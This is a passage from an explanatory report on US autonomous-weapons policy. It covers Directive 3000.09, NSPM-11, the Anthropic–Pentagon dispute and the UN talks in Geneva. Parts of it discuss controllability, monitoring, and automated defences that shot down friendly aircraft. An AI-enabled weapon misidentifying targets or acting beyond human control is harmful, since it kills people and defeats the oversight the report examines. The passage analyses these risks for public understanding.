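| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No rule yet | No rule yet |

### The directive on autonomous weapons

Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current version, which took effect in January 2023, does not ban autonomous weapons. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must leave the people in charge of it "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

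Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The vagueness is deliberate. American diplomats explained in 2016, according to Just Security, that the right level depends on the weapon's operating environment. That is reasonable, since a crew facing a missile has less time to decide than a staff planning a strike on a building. But it leaves investigators with little to measure a hurried approval against, because the standard doesn't settle whether, for example, two minutes is enough time for a commander to spend on a target.

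The testing rules are more concrete. The Department of Defense requires testers to establish that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from the operator. This would help with the drone swarm that arrives after its target tank formation has scattered, provided the commander set a short enough time limit.

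Operators must be able to see the system's status and which actions they and the machine each perform. Such a display might have warned the officer whose order to ready a Patriot battery's launchers set off a launch in 2003. But the requirement was already in force in December 2024, when the people on duty on the *Gettysburg* did not know that their IFF was failing. Aegis is decades older than the directive, and a new design rule has little effect on an existing ship until someone pays to change its equipment.

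The services must also watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests. This may be the document's most useful duty for preventing friendly fire. Such monitoring might have exposed Patriot's overly broad criteria for identifying missiles before the 2003 war.

### Reviews and exemptions

Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon reaches the forces, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment later change beyond what the original approval covered.

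These officials judge a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone fires it. Their approval can't help a crew decide whether a particular track is friendly.

Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected
- weapons with a human on the loop that defend a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles
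- weapons with a human on the loop that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming

The automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis probably fall under the exemption for defending bases and ships. The exemption makes sense because delay is most dangerous in a mass missile attack, and the weapons still have to meet the judgment standard and pass their tests. But it also covers the kind of defence that killed three airmen in 2003. Its restriction to "materiel targets" gives a pilot little protection when the software has mistaken his jet for a missile.

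### Software that only recommends

The directive does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems". Maven proposes targets but fires nothing, so it is probably exempt. A missile that flies to a building chosen by an officer can therefore comply with the directive even if nobody tested the software that proposed the building as a target. Just Security points out that AI tools that plan several steps of an operation don't fit clearly into the Pentagon's categories, and calls for the next revision to specify where they belong.

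Other Pentagon guidance covers more but is weaker. A 2021 memo set out six tenets of "responsible AI", which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.

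Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these gaps are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence of a problem. The office that helps teach the tenets could hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of those posts by February 2026. The GAO official who directed the review stressed that the tenets come from a memo, which doesn't bind the department as an instruction would.

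The April 2026 targeting doctrine directly addresses targeting decisions, but the Pentagon has not released it. According to NDTV, the doctrine contains new material on reducing civilian harm. It also warns that faster future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines without supplying them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". This statement promises human approval but doesn't specify how long a reviewer will have or which decisions count as critical.

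### A revision that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No revised text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest one outsiders can examine, although the Pentagon may have changed its policy without publishing the change.

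Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the update could bring a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. The memorandum orders faster adoption and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". This definition could cover a weapon with a human on the loop, but it might also cover one that nobody can stop until after its first mistake.

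A narrower order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shows that the department is now more worried about the danger of delay than the danger of using a weapon. In his 28 September memo on counter-drone weapons, he tells commanders to weigh both dangers, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and an official who refuses a request has to sign an explanation.

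The memo speeds up buying and approving equipment but doesn't change the rules for using it. It is right to treat delay as a risk, since the soldiers at Tower 22 had no weapon that could shoot down a drone. The memo also forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use, unless a material change creates new risk. This saves time, but it relies on someone noticing the change. A jammer tested at an empty desert outpost may be far more dangerous at a base where friendly drones land all day.

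### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon came to a head over whether a supplier could set its own limits. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude model for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Pentagon wanted to keep every capability available. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to OpenAI and other suppliers. Anthropic sued the Trump administration in March.

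The Pentagon's position has a practical basis, since a commander can't plan around software that its maker may withdraw mid-war. The public can also hold a government to account for the use of force more easily than it can a company. But a company may know better than its customers where its model fails. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which was not a party to the dispute, argues that trained models can go wrong without warning in unfamiliar conditions and that operators can't reliably spot this as it happens. A supplier's limit would also be firmer than a standard that the Pentagon interprets for itself.

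NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on, disable it, or materially change it without government approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

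The wording is somewhat narrower than that. A company can prevent a use if it runs the model on its own computers and can cut off access, but a contract clause forbidding the use doesn't by itself give the company that power. The memorandum's contract rules cover every supplier, whatever the courts decide about the designation of Anthropic.

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would have kept a person involved in the decision to fire, but without guaranteeing them any time to think. Claude was already part of Maven during the war in Iran, where commanders approved the targets, so a ban on fully autonomous use would not have prevented the Minab strike.

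### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to every weapon, whether or not it uses AI. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises the most relevant duties. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm disproportionate to the military advantage, and take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

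Each duty depends on information that a hurried reviewer may lack. An officer who doesn't know that a building has become a school can't distinguish it from a barracks. He can't weigh the harm against the advantage either, because he will assume there are no children inside.

The duty of precaution comes closest to requiring enough time to verify a target, but it requires only what is "feasible", which depends on the situation. A ship's captain with nine to 15 seconds can do very little to verify a target. Planners who chose when to attack could have postponed a doubtful strike until someone had looked at recent images, so they have a much weaker claim that they lacked time. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran took a similar view of the Minab strike. Still, the law sets no minimum time for verification, and lawyers can disagree about what was feasible on the opening day of a war.

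A person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, so they have to judge in advance whether any attack it might make in its area and period of operation would be lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has warned that complying with the law is difficult when people can't predict or limit a weapon's effects.

All three duties exist to protect civilians. A friendly pilot is a combatant on the attacker's own side, and his safety depends mainly on military procedure: rules of engagement, IFF checks, return corridors and the training of the crews below him. Directive 3000.09 covers him, because an attack on friendly forces is an unintended engagement. But the investigators of the Tornado and *Gettysburg* shootdowns mostly asked whether the crews had followed their procedures and acted reasonably. A commander can tighten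 or relax such procedures overnight, without a treaty or an act of Congress.

### Congress

Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A law that answered their concern would have to give reviewers enough time and information. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a five-second minimum, which addresses time but only for autonomous attacks. The group also wants suppliers to document a system's known failures and training data before winning a contract, which would give reviewers some of the information they need.

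Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget, career fields and authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is planning a similar Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it working by October 2027. A single command could make testing more consistent, but its approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply.

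The section was only in the Senate version, and in December Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described congressional support as doubtful. If Congress does not act, Pentagon planners expect the defense secretary to delegate whatever authority he already has.

### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one government can block a new rule.

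The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026, after five days of talks, without a binding agreement. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on one. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. Ukraine, which uses many drones with some autonomy, supported a new protocol or was at least willing to accept one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

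The conference settled for a compromise that gives government experts two years to draw up an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. It pointed out that a month earlier, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. That vote shows how isolated the opponents are, but a large majority carries little weight at the conference because everyone there has to agree.

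Governments also disagree about what people should have to do. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which resembles the American wording. In September 2025, 42 states asked instead for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Neither phrase has an agreed definition, though the second sounds more demanding, since a person who sees only a hostile symbol for a few seconds hardly has meaningful control.

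The ICRC's own proposal is more specific. It would ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and restrict the rest. A predictable system that shoots down missiles could remain legal without a person approving each shot, which is consistent with the argument that missile defence needs speed. How well friendly pilots were protected might then depend on the restrictions placed on that system.

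Even a strong treaty might not cover software like Maven, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. A commander who approves a list of 1,000 targets has intervened, however little time he had for each.

Russian objections over procedure led to the cancellation of some formal sessions in Geneva, according to the Greek site InfoCom. Some observers and former military officials now think treaty supporters should prepare to negotiate outside the convention. They could then finish a text without Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the countries that joined.
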